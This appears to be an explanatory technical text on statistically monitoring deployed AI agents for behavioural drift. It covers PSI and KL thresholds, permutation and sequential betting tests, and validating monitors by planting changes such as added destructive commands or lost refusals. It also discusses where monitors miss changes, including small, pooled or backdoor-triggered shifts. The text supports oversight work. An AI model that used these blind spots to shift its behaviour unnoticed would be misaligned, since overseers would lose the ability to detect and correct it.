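Test prompts can't cover everything an agent does during real work, so some monitors track its actions. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues that watching a system's behaviour detects behavioural change more directly than watching its inputs. One of its examples is MI9, a framework that applies JS and a rank test to an agent's tool use and sequences of events.

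*Agent Drift* (2026) combines 12 measurements into one index. They include a chi-squared test on how often an agent uses each tool, KL on the values it passes to them, and JS on the match between its predicted and actual accuracy. Using different measures for different features is reasonable, but a weighted total can hide a sharp change in one feature when the others are stable. An overseer should also set alarms on the separate measurements.

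The evidence for these agent monitors comes largely from simulations. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) reports that *Agent Drift*'s results, including a 42% fall in task success, come from 847 simulated workflows. In *Recursive Governance* (2026), a monitor using 100 runs per agent passed all ten unchanged agents and flagged all seven to which the researchers had added drift. The drifting agents scored 3.3 to 8.3 times the alarm threshold, so the test does not show how well the monitor would detect a subtle change.

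Some monitors track the AI judges that grade other agents. *Qualixar OS* (2026) suspends a judge if the JS divergence between its original and current scores exceeds 0.877. With natural logarithms, JS divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, so no judge would ever be suspended. With logarithms to base 2, the maximum is 1, but at least 88% of the probability would have to move to trigger a suspension.

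## Setting alarm thresholds and testing the monitor

The alarm threshold should depend on sample size, because two batches of replies from an unchanged model will differ by chance, and smaller batches tend to differ more. A PSI of 0.1 can be ordinary noise in a small log and strong evidence of change in a large one.

### How large PSI gets by chance

Suppose the baseline has n replies and the recent batch has m, and both come from a distribution that puts a share qᵢ in bin i. The difference between the observed shares, Pᵢ − Qᵢ, then averages zero and has a variance of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)(1/n + 1/m). When the shares are close, ln(Pᵢ/Qᵢ) is about (Pᵢ − Qᵢ)/qᵢ, so PSI is about

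Σ (Pᵢ − Qᵢ)²/qᵢ.

The average of each squared difference is its variance, which gives the chance level of PSI:

Σ (1 − qᵢ)(1/n + 1/m) = (number of bins − 1)(1/n + 1/m).

The next table applies this to ten bins. Its last two columns are calculated from the chi-squared distribution with nine degrees of freedom, which PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m) approximately follows.

| Replies on each side | Average PSI, no change | Highest 5% of values start at | Chance of passing 0.1 |
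|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 83% |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 | 1 in 10 million |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.003 | Practically zero |

When nothing has changed, the PSI between two samples of 200 replies each averages just below the usual alarm level, and about one comparison in three raises a false alarm. With 10,000 replies in each sample, a real change could raise PSI to 20 times its no-change average without setting off the alarm.

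The population stability index (PSI) comes from banking, where people use its customary thresholds without reference to error rates, as Yurdakul notes in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (2018). According to *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023), fixed thresholds call for rebuilding a model too often when samples are small and not often enough when they are large.

Simulation gives a better threshold. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes drawing many samples of the planned size from the baseline shares, calculating the PSI of each, and setting the threshold at the value that only 5% of the results exceed. For the four outputs in the running example, with 10,000 replies in each of the two samples being compared, the chi-squared approximation gives a threshold of about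 0.0016. Change A has a PSI of 0.007, which is well above this threshold but far below 0.1.

But a threshold based only on statistical significance becomes too sensitive in large samples. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among a bank's clients rises from 50% to 50.5%. With 100,000 clients, a K-S test gives a p-value of 0.15%, yet hardly anyone would rebuild a model over half a percentage point. An alarm should therefore require a change that is both unlikely to be due to chance and large enough to matter.

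Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured false alarms over 30 simulated days of census records. Each day's batch came from the baseline distribution, so every alarm was false. With ten bins and an alarm level of 0.2, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days at 50 records a day, on 12.2 days at 150 records and on 1.6 days at 200. The chance-level formula accounts for the result at 50 records. It predicts that a single stable feature passes 0.2 on 35% of days, so at least one of the 14 features does so almost daily. At 100 records the formula predicts about 7 days with alarms, but Singh found 29. Sparse bins are a likely reason, because the formula is an approximation that fails when a bin holds only a few records.

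### Stein's lemma and the samples a monitor needs

Stein's lemma gives the rate at which the best possible test reduces false alarms and missed changes as the number of independent outputs, n, grows. If the overseer fixes the false-alarm rate, the chance of a miss shrinks roughly as

e^(−n KL(reference ‖ policy)).

If the overseer fixes the miss rate instead, the chance of a false alarm shrinks roughly as

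e^(−n KL(policy ‖ reference)).

The asymmetry of KL therefore matters in practice, because forward KL sets how fast the miss rate falls as the number of outputs n grows, and reverse KL does the same for the false alarm rate. A miss happens when the policy produces a sample that looks typical of the reference. For such a sample, the log ratio ln(Q/P) averages forward KL per output, so the policy is about e^(−n KL(reference ‖ policy)) times as likely as the reference to produce it.

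For change A, in which destructive commands become a thousand times as likely, a simple test raises an alarm at the first destructive command. After the change, the chance that n outputs contain none is 0.999^n, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 outputs. For change B, in which refusals almost stop, the test raises an alarm if a batch contains no refusals. An unchanged model produces such a batch with probability 0.9^n, which first falls below 5% at 29 outputs.

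| Change | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Outputs | Chance of a miss | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rare command | 0.0010 | 0.0059 | 3,000 | 5% | 0.3% |
| B: lost refusals | 1.06 | 0.108 | 29 | 0.003% | 4.7% |

KL predicts both sample sizes. The number of samples needed to cut an error rate to one in 20 is about ln 20 = 3.0 divided by the relevant KL. In change A, misses are harder to avoid than false alarms, so dividing by the forward KL of 0.0010 gives 3,000 samples. In change B, false alarms are harder to avoid, so dividing by the reverse KL of 0.108 gives 28.

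At a million replies a day, 3,000 outputs arrive in about four minutes, but the monitor must be able to recognize a destructive command in any of them. People reading 100 transcripts a day would need a month to check them. If n outputs contain no destructive command, the overseer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean outputs, the model could still be issuing 300 such commands a day.

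These calculations assume independent outputs. Twenty-nine replies from one long conversation about cooking say almost nothing about refusals.

Well-chosen prompts can reduce the number of samples needed to detect a change. Chauvin and colleagues use prompts that leave two tokens practically tied, and they derive limits on both misses and false alarms. Suppose an altered model always chooses the same one of the two tokens. With 50 baseline samples, a miss is almost impossible. But three new samples from an unchanged model will all be the same token a quarter of the time, so one prompt is not enough. With five independent prompts, this happens on all five only once in about 1,000 checks.

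### Thresholds from shuffled data

A permutation test can set a threshold for any divergence. The monitor pools the baseline and recent outputs, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes, and calculates the divergence between the groups. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled splits whose divergence is at least as large as the one between the original baseline and recent outputs.

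For example, suppose 20 baseline replies include five refusals and 20 recent replies include none. Randomly shuffling the 40 replies between the two groups puts all five refusals in the same group 4.7% of the time, so the p-value is 0.047. Chauvin and colleagues use this kind of test on log-probabilities.

The test is valid only if shuffling would make no difference in an unchanged system. Replies from the same conversation resemble one another, so the monitor should shuffle whole conversations.

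Such a threshold is especially important for Wasserstein distance, because estimates of it converge slowly for high-dimensional outputs such as embeddings. In d > 2 dimensions, the distance between a sample of n points and the distribution it came from typically shrinks only as n^(−1/d). In ten dimensions, going from 1,000 samples to a million only halves it. Convergence is faster if the embeddings lie close to a lower-dimensional surface. The error in MMD shrinks as 1/√n in any number of dimensions, although Rabanser and colleagues warn that kernel tests also lose power in high dimensions.

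A common workaround is sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the data onto many random lines and averages the one-dimensional distances. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 100 lines on a 137.5-million-row table from the shopping company Trendyol. The distance tracked the size of the planted changes fairly well, with a correlation of 0.82. However, the paper used a fixed threshold of 0.05 instead of a permutation test, and the false-alarm rate was about 10%.

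### Watching many features at once

False alarms also become more likely as the number of features grows. If a monitor tests 14 independent features each day at a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one will raise a false alarm on 51% of days. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted rate by the number of tests, so a feature raises an alarm only if its p-value is at most 0.05/14, or about 0.0036. A permutation test then needs at least 279 shuffles, because its smallest possible p-value is 1/(shuffles + 1) when the real split is counted as one arrangement.

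Singh writes that this correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the published tables give identical counts with and without it. The uncorrected K-S test also raised alarms on at most 0.4 of 30 days, though 14 independent tests should have produced alarms on about 15. The software may already have applied a correction by default. Adding a second one needlessly reduces sensitivity, so it is worth checking whether the monitoring library already applies one.

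Pooling everything into one test avoids the correction but can hide a local change. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) planted a mild quality drop in one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, even when a strong AI judge scored 30% of the replies. Separate monitors for each topic detected it with the same number of scored replies.

Columns that behave like identification numbers should not be in the test. In Pullu and colleagues' experiment, the K-S test raised an alarm at every point, with or without a planted change. They attribute this to such columns, combined with differences in how the baseline and recent data were sampled. In a log of assistant replies, conversation numbers and timestamps could cause the same failure.

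### Tests that stay valid under constant checking

Repeated checks also cause false alarms. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) explains that any test designed for one fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if someone keeps applying it to an endless stream. With the 29-output test for lost refusals, this happens quickly, because an unchanged system with a million replies a day produces about 4,700 daily runs of at least 29 replies without a refusal.

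Sequential tests solve this by treating evidence as winnings from a bet. The monitor starts with one unit of money and bets that the system has changed, at odds that are fair if it hasn't. Without a change, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the balance ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The monitor can therefore check after every reply and raise an alarm at 20 units, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Statisticians call this balance an e-process.

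To bet that refusals have fallen from 10% to 1%, the monitor multiplies its stake by 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 after each reply without a refusal and by 0.01/0.10 = 0.1 after each refusal. If the refusal rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is

0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

If refusals stop at the start, the stake passes 20 after 32 replies, only three more than the one-time test needs. But if they stop after 100 ordinary replies with ten refusals, the stake has already fallen below a millionth of a unit, and it would need more than 180 further replies without a refusal to reach 20. The monitor can limit this delay by reserving part of the original stake for bets that begin later. A new bet that starts with a hundredth of a unit when refusals stop reaches 20 in 80 replies.

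Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use betting to compare two versions of a model. They send both versions the same prompts and score each reply, for example for toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier scores how to bet on the next ones. The test divides each payoff by e^ε, where ε is a tolerance, so bets on small differences earn nothing. In one experiment they set ε to the distance between a model and the same model with different sampling settings, which is a sensible way to decide which changes are too small to matter.

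The scores themselves can drift if another AI model acts as the judge. Li therefore has the judge rescore the same 200 human-rated replies at regular intervals, so any shift in their scores must come from the judge. When Li replaced the judge with a newer version, this check detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With only 50 rated replies and less frequent checks, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

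### Planting known changes

The theory assumes independent outputs, suitable features and correct software, so an overseer should also test the finished monitor:

1. Take logs from a stable period, split them at random into a baseline and a recent batch, and run the monitor. Repeat many times. Every alarm is false, which gives the false-alarm rate.
2. Plant one change at a time in the recent batch. Insert destructive commands, replace refusals with answers, or reword ordinary replies.
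3. Vary the strength of the change, the share of replies affected and the batch size. Record how often each measure raises an alarm and how long it takes.
4. Repeat the test with models that someone has actually altered, since edited logs contain only the changes that the tester thought of.

The number of runs limits what the test can show. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 5% has about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 60 runs.

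Rabanser and colleagues used a similar design for images. They applied each change at up to three strengths, to 10%, 50% or all of the images, and included an unchanged control. Chauvin and colleagues' benchmark of altered language models also uses graded changes, such as fine-tuning for 1 to 512 steps. Grading the changes shows where each method stops working. Log-probability tracking could reliably detect the removal of one weight in 1,024, while the MMD test could do so only when half the weights were removed.

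The next table shows results from four evaluations with planted changes. Singh's false-alarm rates are per day and Li's are per stream of 1,200 replies, so rates can be compared only within one evaluation. Page–Hinkley is an older change detector, and Li set its threshold using streams without a change.

| Evaluation | Planted change | Monitor | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | Ages raised by up to 20 years | PSI | 84% | 5% |
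| Singh | Same | K-S test | 90% | 1% |
| Singh | Same | MMD | 0% | 0% |
| Pullu and colleagues | Four kinds, in shopping data | MMD | 80.4% | 3.2% |
| Pullu and colleagues | Same | K-S test | 100% | 100% |
| Richter and colleagues | Safety training removed | Betting test | Almost 80% for the smallest changes | Below 5% |
| Li | New version of the AI judge | Betting test | 97% | 3% |
| Li | Same | Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% |
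| Li | Same | Repeated z-test | 73% | 75% |

Without the last column, the K-S test would look perfect in Pullu and colleagues' evaluation, and the repeated z-test would look reasonably good in Li's. The z-test checks whether a recent average differs from the baseline, and Li describes repeating it on a rolling window as standard industry practice.

MMD's results range from useless to good. In Singh's test, only one of 14 columns changed, and the listed data preparation steps don't include rescaling. A default kernel compares rows by their total distance, so columns with very large values may have hidden a 20-year change in age. In Pullu and colleagues' test, neither MMD nor sliced Wasserstein distance worked reliably when the planted change affected less than 0.6% of rows. Both evaluations used tables of records, so they are weak evidence of how well MMD would work on replies from an assistant.

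### Opposite blind spots and direct counts

Planted changes can also show which measures complement each other. The table gives the chance that each of three alarms goes off in a batch of 3,000 independent replies. These chances are calculated from the probabilities in the running example and assume the baseline is known precisely.

| Alarm | No change | A: rare command | B: lost refusals | C: rewording |
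|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI above 0.1, four bins | Below 1% | Below 1% | Above 99% | Above 99% |
| PSI above 0.1, both wordings in one bin | Below 1% | Below 1% | Above 99% | Below 1% |
| At least one destructive command | Below 1% | 95% | Below 1% | Below 1% |

Together, the second and third alarms detect both changes that matter, and neither fires on the rewording. Adding JS would do little to help detect change A, because JS misses the same kind of change that PSI does.

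The direct count is still necessary even with more sophisticated tests. Richter and colleagues say their test is not designed to find highly isolated changes such as backdoors, which ordinary prompts may never trigger. The count also needs its own threshold.

The reference averages one destructive command a day, so an alarm set at five or more in a day goes off by chance about once every 270 days. If the rate rises tenfold, to ten a day, the alarm has a 97% chance of going off on the first day. The same rise changes PSI by only about 0.00002.

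However, the count has to be accurate. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 adds about 100 false counts a day, with a standard deviation of ten. A rise from one real command a day to ten would be hidden by that noise, although the thousand a day after change A would still stand out. Counting the commands that the server receives is usually more reliable than searching the text of replies for them.
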